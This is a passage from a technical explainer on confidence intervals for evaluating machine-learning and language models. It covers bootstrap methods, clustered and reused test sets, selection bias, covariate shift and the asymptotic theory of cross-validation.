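The bootstrap needs no formula for the variance, so it suits metrics such as the median or balanced accuracy. Its 95% percentile interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the metric's values across the resampled test sets. A bootstrap that also retrains the model would estimate a different quantity.

The bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap, or BCa, uses the same resampled values but chooses different percentiles:

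$$\alpha_1 = \Phi\left(z_0 + \frac{z_0 - z}{1 - a(z_0 - z)}\right), \qquad \alpha_2 = \Phi\left(z_0 + \frac{z_0 + z}{1 - a(z_0 + z)}\right).$$

The bias constant $z_0$ is the normal quantile for the share of resampled values at or below the original estimate, and it is zero if that share is one half. The acceleration $a$ measures how skewed the changes in the estimate are when each test example is left out in turn. For an average loss, $a$ is the skewness of the losses divided by $6\sqrt m$. With three mistakes in 100 it is 0.092, and if $z_0$ were zero the interval would run from the 4.8th to the 99.2nd percentile of the resampled values. This shifts both ends upwards, which is the right direction when a test set may have missed rare mistakes.

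Neither version can produce a mistake that isn't in the test set. If the model makes no mistakes there, it makes none in any resample, and the interval has zero width, as the Wald interval does.

### Coverage in medical image analysis

André and colleagues tested these methods on data from real models. Alongside their 12 classification tasks, they used 12 segmentation tasks, in which a model outlines a structure such as a tumour, again with 19 trained models. For each model on each task, they smoothed the recorded results into a continuous distribution and treated it as the true distribution. They then drew 10,000 test sets from it at each of several sizes, mostly from 10 to 250 images, and counted how often each method's interval contained the true value. Because the models stay fixed, this is training-conditional coverage, measured on a smoothed copy of the population. The main findings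 held when they changed the smoothing method.

The methods differed most on the smallest test sets, and the differences mattered only below about 25 images. With ten images, the Wilson interval for accuracy had a median coverage close to 95%, compared with 91% for the percentile bootstrap and 88% for BCa. At that size, though, the intervals for classification were about 0.5 wide, too wide to be much use. For the average Dice score, which measures the overlap between the model's outline and the reference, Student's t interval had 92.5% coverage with ten images, compared with 88% to 89% for the bootstrap.

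The number of images needed for a reliable interval depends heavily on the metric. For a typical model and task, the percentile interval reached 92.5% coverage at about 25 images for the average Dice score and the AUC, 50 for balanced accuracy and 75 for the average distance between the predicted and reference outlines. Accuracy reached 94% coverage at about 50 images, while balanced accuracy needed three times as many because it gives a rare class the same weight as a common one, even if the rare class has only a handful of images. Among segmentation metrics, skewness explained about 48% of the variation in how fast coverage approached 95%. Distances between outlines have no upper limit, so a few very bad outlines can dominate their average.

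These are medians, and some cases were much worse. With 50 test images, all the percentile bootstrap's severe coverage failures for accuracy came from data sets with unbalanced classes, as did 18 of the 23 for balanced accuracy. BCa intervals for the median also failed, and their coverage fell as the test set grew. Leaving out one example at a time gives at most three different medians, so the estimate of $a$ is unreliable. BCa is the default in the Python library SciPy, but André and colleagues found the percentile method more robust overall.

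Hoeffding's interval was typically more than three times as wide as the t or percentile interval. The empirical Bernstein interval was even wider than Hoeffding's up to about 200 images, and at 2,000 images it was still more than twice as wide as the t interval. André and colleagues attribute the extra width to requiring a guarantee that holds for any distribution. Results for Gaffke's interval, which they did not test, suggest that much of it comes from these two particular inequalities.

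### Small language-model evaluations

Tests of language models can be small because expert-written questions are expensive. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition that developers use as a benchmark, has 15 problems. If a model solves all of them, the Wald interval for its accuracy runs from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from about 80% to 100%. Miller recommended normal-approximation intervals for language-model tests, but Bowyer and colleagues argue against using them with fewer than a few hundred questions.

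Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 tests for each, with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap also fell short of 95%, but the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval came close to it at every size. Because the 92.5% is an average over all accuracies, it understates the problem for models that are nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

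The Bayesian interval starts from a uniform prior distribution over the possible accuracies and updates it with the test results. After $S$ right answers to $m$ questions, the updated distribution is $\text{Beta}(1+S,\,1+m-S)$, and the interval runs between its 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles. For 100 right answers out of 100, the interval for the error rate is 0.03% to 3.6%. Good average coverage is guaranteed in the simulation because it drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution. Bowyer and colleagues also ran more informative tests, drawing accuracies from other distributions, such as ones favouring strong models. In those tests, the Bayesian intervals generally covered at least as well as the normal ones, and often better when the test was small.

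They also found that every non-Bayesian method they tried for comparing two models on the same questions had coverage well below the nominal level in small samples. For the F1 score, the bootstrap's coverage was again too low, while an interval based on a uniform prior over the four outcome categories had coverage close to nominal.

Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal approximation is usually good enough when its assumptions hold. However, they argue that an analyst cannot easily tell in advance whether a test set is large enough, and that the alternatives are about as easy to compute and no worse on large test sets.

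## What if test examples are dependent, reused or drawn from another population?

The intervals so far, including the exact ones for small test sets, assume that once the model is fixed, the test losses are independent draws from the population of interest. This assumption commonly fails because several test examples come from one patient or text, analysts use the test set to choose the model they then evaluate on it, or the test examples come from a different population than the one where people will use the model. In each case, the usual interval's coverage can stay below the nominal level however large the test set becomes.

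### Clustered test examples

Suppose a test set contains $b$ images from each of $J$ patients, so $m = Jb$. Images from one patient look alike, so a model that misreads one tends to misread the others. Conditioning on the training data does not remove this correlation, because it comes from the test examples themselves. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the loss and $\rho$ the correlation between the losses on two images of the same patient. If different patients are independent, the variance of the measured error combines $m$ variances and $Jb(b-1)$ covariances:

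$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat R) = \frac{1}{m^2}\big[m\sigma^2 + Jb(b-1)\rho\sigma^2\big] = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\big[1 + (b-1)\rho\big].$$

Statisticians call the last factor the design effect. With 1,000 images from 100 patients and a correlation of 0.3, it is $1 + 9 \times 0.3 = 3.7$. The true standard error is therefore $\sqrt{3.7} = 1.92$ times the usual one, and the nominal 95% interval covers the model risk only about 69% of the time. The 1,000 images carry as much information as 270 independent ones, and taking more images of the same 100 patients cannot raise that number above 333. Adding patients makes the estimate more precise, but the usual standard error shrinks at the same rate, so coverage stays at 69%.

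The analyst does not need to know $\rho$ to correct the interval. The cluster-robust variance estimate adds up the deviations within each patient before squaring them:

$$\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}_{\text{cl}}(\hat R) = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{c=1}^{J}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(L_i - \hat R)\Big)^2.$$

Squaring a patient's total includes the products between that patient's losses, which account for the covariance. The central limit theorem now applies to the patients' totals, which are independent, so the number of patients has to be large, not just the number of images. If every patient has the same number of images, the method is equivalent to treating each patient's average loss as a single observation. If the numbers differ, the analyst also has to choose between estimating the average over images and the average over patients, because the first gives more weight to patients with many images.

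With few clusters, the estimate tends to be too small because the formula measures deviations from the average of the same few patients. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites a minimum of about 50 clusters from the econometric literature. With fewer clusters, *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) describes using Student's t distribution with $J-1$ degrees of freedom, which has long been the default in the statistics program Stata. With ten patients, this raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.26.

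### Related questions and repeated answers

Language-model tests often contain groups of related questions. In 2024, Miller computed the usual and clustered standard errors for Anthropic's models on three such tests. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the usual one. Understating the standard error by that factor would reduce the coverage of a nominal 95% interval to about 48%. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and only 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H. The MGSM ratio implies a correlation of about 0.28 between the scores on two translations of the same problem.

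Repeated answers to one question also form a cluster. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) gives the correlation between two answers to the same question as

$$\rho = \frac{\text{variance between questions}}{\text{variance between questions} + \text{variance between answers}}.$$

In Miller's example of uniformly distributed difficulty, $\rho$ is 1/3. With ten answers per question, the design effect is $1 + 9/3 = 4$. Counting every answer as a separate observation therefore makes the interval half as wide as it should be, with coverage of about 67%. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) notes that one widely used index ran a 30-question mathematics test ten times. If a model always gave the same answer to a given question, treating the 300 results as independent would make the interval about 3.2 times too narrow.

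Some tests need corrections for both repeated attempts and related examples. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which measures illegal behaviour by AI agents, has 600 requests derived from 60 original ones, and each agent attempts every request ten times. To compute an agent's standard error, the paper averages its ten scores on each request, then clusters the 600 averages by original request.

If an evaluator cares only about the questions in the test, their selection adds no uncertainty. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary by the US standards agency NIST of its 2026 report, calls performance on those questions benchmark accuracy and performance on the wider set of similar questions generalized accuracy. In the example with ten answers per question, the interval for generalized accuracy is about 2.4 times as wide as the one for benchmark accuracy, so two models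 can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Wang thinks a fixed set of questions is the right target in cases such as a driving test with published questions, but not for most language-model tests.

Many tests now use another language model to grade the answers. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that disagreement between such judges adds variance that more questions cannot reduce. A judge's leniency affects every score it gives, so the whole test set becomes one cluster. If different judges' average scores have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, a score from one randomly chosen judge has a standard error of at least 2 points. Averaging the scores of four randomly chosen judges would lower that minimum to 1 point.

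### Choosing the best model on the test set

The usual interval is derived by assuming that the test examples had no influence on the model. Choosing the model with the best test score violates this assumption, even if nobody trained on the test set, because its score is probably partly due to luck.

Suppose 20 models have the same true error rate and their measured errors are independent. The winner is the model with the lowest measured error, and its interval misses the true rate if that measurement is more than 1.96 standard errors too low. The probability that none of the 20 measurements is that low is

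$$0.975^{20} = 0.60,$$

so the nominal 95% interval covers the winner's true error rate only about 60% of the time. On average, the lowest of 20 measurements is 1.87 standard errors below the true rate. For models with a true error rate of 10% and 1,000 test examples, the winner's measured error would average about 8.2%.

Models tested on the same examples usually have correlated errors, which makes the problem smaller. If the correlation between every pair of models' errors is 0.5, close to what Wang found for language models, coverage is about 79%. The problem is also small if one model is so much better than the others that it would win on almost any test set.

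The simplest correction is Bonferroni's. With $M$ models, the analyst computes each interval at level $1-\alpha/M$, so the chance that at least one interval misses its model's true performance is at most $\alpha$. The winner's interval is one of the $M$, so its coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ however correlated the models' results are. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the multiplier on the standard error rises from 1.96 to 3.02 for 20 models and to 4.06 for 1,000.

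Bonferroni's correction makes intervals wider than necessary when the models tend to fail on the same examples. *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance* (Rink and Brannath, 2022) accounts for this correlation by bootstrapping the test set and basing the correction on the distribution of the largest standardised score among the candidates. The method gives a lower confidence bound for the performance of the chosen model, with its training data held fixed. In the paper's simulations, the bounds reached the nominal coverage. On small samples, taking several candidates to the final evaluation also produced better models than choosing one beforehand.

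If the analyst chooses the best model on a validation set and then measures its performance on test examples that were not used in the choice, the usual interval applies without the correction. This requires extra labelled data.

Claims about a ranking need a similar correction. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026). Testing all six pairs at the 5% level produced at least one false difference in 19% of simulations, compared with 4% after Bonferroni correction. Among six real models on 1,497 questions from the MMLU-Pro test, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and 3 afterwards.

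### Public benchmarks that many people reuse

Developers see earlier scores on a public benchmark and build their next models in response. Bonferroni's correction must therefore cover every model that could have resulted from any sequence of scores, not only the models submitted.

This number is manageable if developers receive little feedback. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, let AI agents submit up to 50 models to a validation set and reported only whether each one beat the best so far. The first model always counts as an improvement, so a seventh improvement can arise in at most $\binom{49}{6}$, or about 14 million, ways. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality with Bonferroni's correction over $N$ possibilities gives the margin

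$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\alpha)}{2m}}.$$

With 5,000 validation examples and the 5% error probability divided among seven possible improvements, the margin is 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh. Multiplying the number of possibilities by 14 million only doubles the margin, because the margin depends on the logarithm of that number. The agents found models as good as those they found with full numerical scores.

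Years of test-set reuse did less damage than worst-case theory suggested. Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original collection procedure. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models ranked in nearly the same order. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) attributes most of these drops to a change in the images rather than to overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, where entrants see their scores on public test data but the final ranking uses private data. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes the public scores as a remarkably good guide to the private ranking.

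Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect of selecting models on the test set by training 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks. For each of eight architectures per benchmark, they tried 30 random training settings and picked the best one using either a validation set or the test set itself. Picking on the test set raised the reported accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.2 to 2.8 points on the language tasks. The CIFAR-10 models picked in the two ways did about equally well on 2,000 new images. When only one model in a comparison was picked on the test set, 18 of the 40 architectures moved up the ranking, but when all models were, only 2 of the 40 changed places and the winner never changed.

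These results are more reassuring for rankings than for confidence intervals. For 35 of the 40 architectures, the average gain was smaller than the standard deviation between repeated runs. But that standard deviation also includes variation from changing the training data and settings, whereas the usual interval accounts only for the choice of test examples. A bias of one standard error reduces the coverage of a 95% interval to 83%. Fregonara and colleagues also note that random search is a weak way to exploit a test set, and that methods that learn from earlier scores might produce larger gains.

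Deliberate exploitation of the validation data works much better. When Bertran and colleagues gave their agents access to these data and told them to maximise the validation score by any means, the score was more than 10% better than on unseen data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies benchmarks that score several tasks at once, where a model can be best under one weighting of the tasks and not under another. The test set size needed to keep the best scores accurate after $M$ submissions grows like $\log M$ if the number of tasks is fixed, and like $\sqrt M$ once the number of tasks is proportional to $\log M$ or larger.

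Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random combinations of two existing models and using the feedback to build a final model. When the benchmark released task-by-task scores for submissions that no earlier one had beaten on every task, the attacker finished first on the reused data but not on held-out data in 95% of trials. When it released only overall scores that set a new record, this happened in about half of trials. It is not known how often ordinary model development has the same effect.

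### A test set from another population

The ImageNet result illustrates an error that no correction for reuse would remove. Let $P$ be the population that supplied the test examples and $Q$ the one where people will use the model, and write $R_P$ and $R_Q$ for the model's risks in the two. The error in the estimate splits into

$$\hat R - R_Q = (\hat R - R_P) + (R_P - R_Q).$$

Sampling error shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$, but the difference between the error rates in $P$ and $Q$ does not depend on the test set. If a classifier has an error rate of 8% in $P$ and 10% in $Q$, a nominal 95% interval computed from 1,000 examples from $P$ contains $Q$'s 10% about 36% of the time. With 10,000 examples it almost never does, because the interval narrows around 8%.

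Under one assumption, the analyst can correct for the difference. Covariate shift means that the inputs have a different distribution in $Q$ but the distribution of the answer for any given input is the same. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the densities of the inputs in the two populations, let $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$. Since the expected loss at each input is the same in both populations,

$$R_Q = \int \mathbb{E}[L \mid x]\,q(x)\,dx = \int \mathbb{E}[L \mid x]\,w(x)\,p(x)\,dx = \mathbb{E}_P[w(X)L].$$

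The importance-weighted estimate is the average of $w(X_i)L_i$ over the test set. As *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) states, every input that can occur in $Q$ must also be possible in $P$. With known weights and the model fixed, the products $w(X_i)L_i$ are i.i.d., so the usual interval applies to them if their variance is finite. The variance of the estimate is

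$$\frac1m\Big(\mathbb{E}_Q[w(X)L^2] - R_Q^2\Big).$$

Suppose older patients make up 10% of the test population but 50% of the target population, and a classifier is wrong for 20% of them and 5% of everyone else. Older patients get a weight of 5 and the others 0.56. Weighting corrects the estimated error rate from 6.5% to the target population's 12.5%, but with 1,000 test examples the standard error is 2.2 percentage points. A thousand examples from the target population would give 1.05 points, so the weighted test set is about as precise as 220 target examples. The usual formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, gives about 360, because it ignores that mistakes are more common where the weights are large.

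When the two populations differ more, the variance can be infinite. For example, if the inputs are normal with the same mean in both populations, the weights have infinite variance once the standard deviation in $P$ is 0.71 times that in $Q$ or less. *Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias* (2017) notes more generally that the estimate becomes less certain as the test data cover a narrower part of the target population. *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection* (2018) studies the skewness of the estimate's distribution. Most test sets miss the rare inputs with very large weights, so the estimate is usually too low, and the sample variance is then usually too low as well.

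The weights are rarely known. Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift*, consider an analyst who has labelled examples from $P$ and $m_Q$ unlabelled inputs $X'_j$ from $Q$. They estimate both the weights and the expected loss $h(x)$ at each input, and combine them:

$$\frac{1}{m_Q}\sum_{j=1}^{m_Q}\hat h(X'_j) + \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \hat w(X_i)\big(L_i - \hat h(X_i)\big).$$

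The second sum averages to zero if $\hat h$ is right, whatever the weights, and corrects the error in $\hat h$ if the weights are right. The estimate is therefore consistent if either model is right, but not if both are wrong. In their simulations, the unweighted estimate was 12% too low, while the combined one was about 1% off when flexible models were used for both $\hat h$ and the weights.

Morrison and colleagues applied the method to a model that predicts lung cancer, using 25,825 participants in a screening trial who were less diverse and more educated than the Americans eligible for screening. A national survey supplied the model inputs for 189 eligible people. The combined estimate of the model's average squared error was 0.049 (standard error 0.0067), substantially higher than the unweighted estimate. They computed the standard error by resampling both data sets, because the usual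 formula ignores the uncertainty from estimating the weights and from having inputs for only 189 people from the target population.

The survey did not record who later developed cancer, so it could not show whether people with the same characteristics had the same cancer risk in both populations. If their risks differed, the weighted estimate would still be biased, and detecting that bias would require labelled examples from the target population.

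## How can cross-validation give an interval when its folds share training data?

Cross-validation tests a model on every example, but its losses lack the independence that the usual test-set interval assumes. With 1,000 examples and ten folds, any two of the ten models share 800 of their 900 training examples. Each example supplies one held-out loss and also helps train the nine models tested on the other folds.

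One model tests all the examples in a fold, so their losses are independent given its training data. When two examples are in different folds, each is in the training set of the model that tests the other, so an unusual value of either can change the other's loss. The ordinary central limit theorem does not cover this dependence.

Bayle and colleagues proved that for many algorithms the dependence caused by shared training data is too weak to matter in large samples. The interval can then be computed as if all $N$ held-out losses were independent. If the ten models make 130 mistakes on the 1,000 examples, the 95% interval for the $k$-fold test error runs from 10.9% to 15.1%, the same as for 130 mistakes on a separate test set of 1,000.

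### Splitting each held-out loss into two parts

Let $Z_i = (X_i, Y_i)$ be example $i$, $\hat f^{(j(i))}$ the model tested on it, and $L_i$ the resulting held-out loss. The cross-validation estimate $\hat R_{\text{cv}}$ is the average of the $L_i$, and the target $R_{\text{cv}}$ is the average risk of the $k$ models. Each model is trained on $n = N(1-1/k)$ of the $N$ examples.

The proof replaces each held-out loss with a quantity that depends on one example only. For an example $z = (x, y)$, let

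$$\bar\ell_n(z) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\hat f_n(x), y)\big],$$

where the average runs over random training sets and $z$ stays fixed. With 0-1 loss this is the probability that a model trained on a random training set gets $z$ wrong. Its mean over examples is the algorithm risk $R_n(\mathcal{A})$. Each held-out loss, measured from its own model's risk, then splits into two parts:

$$L_i - R\big(\hat f^{(j(i))}\big) = \big[\bar\ell_n(Z_i) - R_n(\mathcal{A})\big] + \Delta_i.$$

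The bracket measures how much harder example $i$ is than an average example for a typical model. The remainder $\Delta_i$ is whatever is peculiar to this example and this model together. With $\bar\sigma_n^2 = \operatorname{Var}(\bar\ell_n(Z))$, averaging over all examples gives

$$\frac{\sqrt N\,(\hat R_{\text{cv}} - R_{\text{cv}})}{\bar\sigma_n} = \frac{1}{\bar\sigma_n\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^N\big[\bar\ell_n(Z_i) - R_n(\mathcal{A})\big] + \frac{1}{\bar\sigma_n\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^N \Delta_i.$$

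Bayle and colleagues call the estimate asymptotically linear if the last term converges to 0 in probability. The error of cross-validation then behaves like the average of a single function over $N$ independent examples.

The rest of the proof is short. The terms in the first sum are i.i.d. at each sample size, so, as with a separate test set, the sum has a standard normal limit if the squared standardised terms are uniformly integrable. By Slutsky's theorem, adding the vanishing second sum leaves that limit unchanged. A second use of the theorem replaces $\bar\sigma_n$ with a consistent estimate $\hat\sigma$, which gives the interval

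$$\hat R_{\text{cv}} \pm z_{\alpha/2}\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt N}.$$

A simple case shows how small the remainder can be. Suppose $Y$ is standard normal, each model predicts the mean of its training examples, and the loss is the squared error. A model whose training mean is $a$ has risk $1 + a^2$, so

$$L_i - R\big(\hat f^{(j(i))}\big) = (Y_i^2 - 1) - 2aY_i.$$

The first part depends only on example $i$, and the remainder $\Delta_i = -2aY_i$ is small because $a$ is typically about $1/\sqrt n$. After division by $\sqrt N$, the sum of the first parts has variance 2 and the sum of the remainders has variance $8/n$. The two sums are uncorrelated, so with 900 training examples per model, the remainders add 0.4% to the variance.

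### Why stability makes the remainder vanish

Bayle and colleagues' main condition concerns loss stability. Take a model trained on $n$ examples, and let $L$ be its loss on a new example and $R$ its risk. Replace one training example with an independent draw, retrain, and call the new loss and risk $L'$ and $R'$. The loss stability is

$$\gamma = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big((L - R) - (L' - R')\big)^2\Big].$$

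The remainder vanishes if $\gamma$ is of smaller order than $\bar\sigma_n^2/N$. This follows from the mean square of $\sum\Delta_i/\sqrt N$, which is $1/N$ times the sum of all the expected products $\mathbb{E}[\Delta_i\Delta_{i'}]$.

- When $i = i'$, hold the example fixed, so that $\Delta_i$ varies only with the $n$ training examples. The Efron–Stein inequality bounds the variance of any function of independent variables by half the sum of the mean squared changes from redrawing each variable in turn. Here that gives at most $n\gamma/2$.
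- When the two examples are in the same fold, their remainders are independent with mean zero given the training data, so the product averages to zero.
- When they are in different folds, replace example $i'$ with an independent draw in the training set of the model that tests $i$. The new $\Delta_i$ no longer depends on $Z_{i'}$, and $\Delta_{i'}$ averages to zero over draws of $Z_{i'}$, so their product averages to zero. Subtracting it changes nothing. After the same step for the other example, $\mathbb{E}[\Delta_i\Delta_{i'}]$ is the average product of two changes, each with mean square $\gamma$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is at most $\gamma$.

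There are $N$ products of the first kind and $Nn$ of the last, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^N\Delta_i\Big)^2\right] \le \frac1N\Big(N\cdot\frac{n\gamma}{2} + Nn\,\gamma\Big) = \frac32\,n\gamma.$$

Two examples in different folds can influence each other's losses only through the models they help to train. The covariance of their losses is therefore a product of two small changes, and even $n$ such covariances per example have a small sum. In the normal example $\gamma = 8/n^2$, so the bound is $12/n$, compared with the true value of $8/n$.

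Subtracting each model's risk from its losses makes the condition easier to meet. If replacing a training example raised the loss by the same amount on every new example, $\gamma$ would be zero, because the target $R_{\text{cv}}$ would move by the same amount as the estimate.

For a fixed number of folds, such as ten, a weaker condition is enough. Let $\mathcal{D}_n$ be the training data of one model. The condition is

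$$\frac{1}{\bar\sigma_n^2}\operatorname{Var}\Big(\ell(\hat f_n(X), Y) - \bar\ell_n(X, Y)\;\Big|\;\mathcal{D}_n\Big) \xrightarrow{p} 0.$$

This condition requires the fitted model's loss on each example to be close to a typical model's, up to a constant difference across all examples. Given the training data, the remainders within one fold are independent with mean zero and exactly this variance, so their sum is small compared with $\bar\sigma_n\sqrt N$. The total over ten folds is then also small, however the folds depend on one another, so the proof does not have to compare examples across folds. The argument weakens as the number of folds grows, and for leave-one-out cross-validation the loss stability condition is more useful.

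Bayle and colleagues give an example where only the weaker condition holds. A model predicts $Y$ with the training average of another variable $X$, which has the same mean as $Y$ but infinite variance. The loss stability is infinite, but the training averages still converge to the mean, so ten-fold cross-validation has its normal limit if the fourth moment of $Y$ is finite.

Dudoit and van der Laan proved a central limit theorem for cross-validation in 2005. According to Bayle and colleagues, that theorem requires a bounded loss, excludes leave-one-out cross-validation, and comes without a consistent variance estimate. It also requires the loss of the fitted model to converge to that of a model with the lowest possible risk. The 2020 theorem by Bayle and colleagues does not require the fitted models to converge.

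### Which algorithms are stable enough

If the models keep making errors as the sample grows, $\bar\sigma_n^2$ usually stays above some positive number. The loss stability then has to shrink faster than $1/N$. Two broad classes of algorithms easily meet this condition. The first minimises a strongly convex objective with bounded slopes, such as a loss with a squared penalty on the coefficients. The second is stochastic gradient descent, which updates a model one example at a time, under suitable conditions on the loss and step sizes. In both, replacing one training example changes the loss on any new example by order $1/n$, so $\gamma$ is of order $1/n^2$.

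Bayle and colleagues also name nearest-neighbour methods, decision trees and ensembles, and call the one-nearest-neighbour rule suitably stable even though it fits its training data perfectly. But that rule fails the stability condition when labels are noisy. Suppose the correct label is always 0 but 10% of recorded labels are flipped at random. Replacing one of the $n$ training examples changes a new example's nearest neighbour with probability about $2/n$, and the new neighbour has a different label 18% of the time. Thus $n\gamma$ stays near 0.36 as $n$ grows, while $\bar\sigma_n^2$ is about 0.058, so the condition fails. Averaging over more neighbours helps. In regression with squared error and $q$ neighbours, $\gamma$ is of order $1/(qn)$, which is small enough if $q$ grows with the sample size.

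The condition depends on how large $\gamma$ is relative to $\bar\sigma_n^2$, and this matters most when an analyst uses cross-validation to compare two algorithms, because the variance of the difference between their losses can tend to zero. *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* (Bayle, Janson and Mackey, 2025) studies the Lasso, a linear regression whose penalty sets some coefficients to exactly zero. In a linear model with normal data, one Lasso fit easily satisfies the condition, but the difference between two fits with slightly different penalties does not if some true coefficients are zero and the penalties are in the usual range. The variance $\bar\sigma_n^2$ of the difference then shrinks like $1/n^2$, but $\gamma$ shrinks no faster than $1/n^{2.5}$, so the ratio $n\gamma/\bar\sigma_n^2$ grows at least as fast as $\sqrt n$.

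The penalty's threshold explains the slower rate. For a coefficient whose true value is zero, the two fits differ by an amount of order $1/n$ if both keep it and by nothing if both drop it. Replacing one training example pushes the estimate across the threshold with a probability of order $1/\sqrt n$, so the mean squared change in the difference between the fits is of order $1/\sqrt n \times 1/n^2$. In their simulations, the interval for a single Lasso fit had accurate coverage, while the interval for the difference had coverage far below its nominal level.

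### Two estimates of the variance

The interval needs an estimate of $\bar\sigma_n^2$, the variance of the average loss $\bar\ell_n(Z)$. The held-out losses come from particular models, so their spread instead reflects the variance of one model's loss over new examples. On average, that variance lies between $\bar\sigma_n^2$ and $\bar\sigma_n^2 + n\gamma/2$, so the two variances are interchangeable in large samples under the stability condition.

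Bayle and colleagues analyse two estimates. The within-fold estimate computes the sample variance of the losses in each fold and averages the $k$ results. With $\hat R_j$ as the average loss in fold $j$, it is

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{in}} = \frac1k\sum_{j=1}^k \frac{1}{N/k - 1}\sum_{i \in \text{fold } j}\big(L_i - \hat R_j\big)^2.$$

The all-pairs estimate ignores the folds:

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{all}} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big(L_i - \hat R_{\text{cv}}\big)^2.$$

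The all-pairs estimate gets its name from an equivalent formula, which averages $\tfrac12(L_i - L_{i'})^2$ over all pairs of examples. For 0-1 loss, it reduces to $\hat R_{\text{cv}}(1 - \hat R_{\text{cv}})$, so the interval requires only the cross-validated error rate and $N$. The within-fold estimate requires the error rate of each fold.

Suppose five of the ten folds have 10 mistakes in 100 and the other five have 16. The within-fold variance estimate is 0.1133 and the all-pairs estimate is 0.1131, a difference too small to affect the interval. Neither requires training more models.

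The within-fold variance estimate compares only losses from the same model, so the model's own risk cancels, and the estimate is consistent under the same conditions as the central limit theorem. The all-pairs variance estimate also compares losses from different models, whose risks may differ, so it needs one more condition. When one training example changes, the mean squared change in the loss itself, without subtracting the risk, must be of smaller order than $k\bar\sigma_n^2/N$.

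Leave-one-out cross-validation requires the all-pairs estimate, because a fold with one example has no sample variance. The extra condition is then mild because $k = N$, so the mean squared change only has to become small compared with $\bar\sigma_n^2$. Bayle and colleagues believe theirs is the first consistent variance estimate for leave-one-out.

### Centring on the algorithm risk instead

The theorem above concerns the average risk of the $k$ models in one run. Austern and Zhou (2020), in *Asymptotics of Cross-Validation*, proved a limit theorem for that target and another for the algorithm risk. Their theorem for the average risk has the same normal limit as that of Bayle and colleagues but requires stricter conditions. One condition limits how much the effect of replacing one training example can change when a second is also replaced.

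When the target is the algorithm risk, the variance changes:

$$\sqrt N\,\big(\hat R_{\text{cv}} - R_n(\mathcal{A})\big) \xrightarrow{d} N\big(0,\; \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + 2\rho\big).$$

The validation term $\sigma_1^2$ is the variance of a model's loss over new examples, which the within-fold and all-pairs estimates capture. The training term $\sigma_2^2$ is the limit of $n\operatorname{Var}(R(\hat f_n))$. The last term arises because every example is used for both training and validation, and it equals twice the covariance between an example's average loss and $n$ times its effect on the risk of a model it helps to train. O'Connell and Speiser show that to leading order the total variance does not depend on $k$.

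This theorem also requires that replacing one training example changes the model risk by at most order $1/n$, and that replacing a second example changes that effect by an amount of smaller order than $1/n^{1.5}$.

In the earlier waiting-time example, with absolute error as the reported loss, $\sigma_1^2 = 0.459$, $\sigma_2^2 = 0.070$ and $\rho = 0.125$, so $\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + 2\rho \approx 0.778$. An interval based on $\sigma_1^2$ alone still covers the $k$-fold test error 95% of the time in large samples, but it covers the algorithm risk only about 87% of the time. That is lower than the 93% for a separate test set as large as the training set, because the covariance $\rho$ is positive. An unusually long wait has a large loss when held out, and it also raises the predictions of the models trained on it, which increases their risk.

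The covariance can also be negative. Austern and Zhou analysed ridge regression, which penalises the squared size of the coefficients, with ordinary squared error as the reported loss. If the two halves of a 2-fold run were independent, the estimate would have half the variance of an estimate from a single half-and-half split. In their example, the variance was smaller by a factor of 3.4, which implies a negative covariance. For linear discriminant analysis, a classifier based on the average of each class, the factor was 1.6 for one data distribution and 2.4 for another. The ridge result is an exception to the weakly positive covariance that Lei expects in general, reasoning that a "good" example has a low loss and also improves the models trained on it.

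Lei also gives a condition under which the two targets lead to the same interval. Let $r_n$ be the root mean square change in the model risk when one training example is replaced. If $n r_n$ is small compared with $\bar\sigma_n$, the Efron–Stein inequality gives

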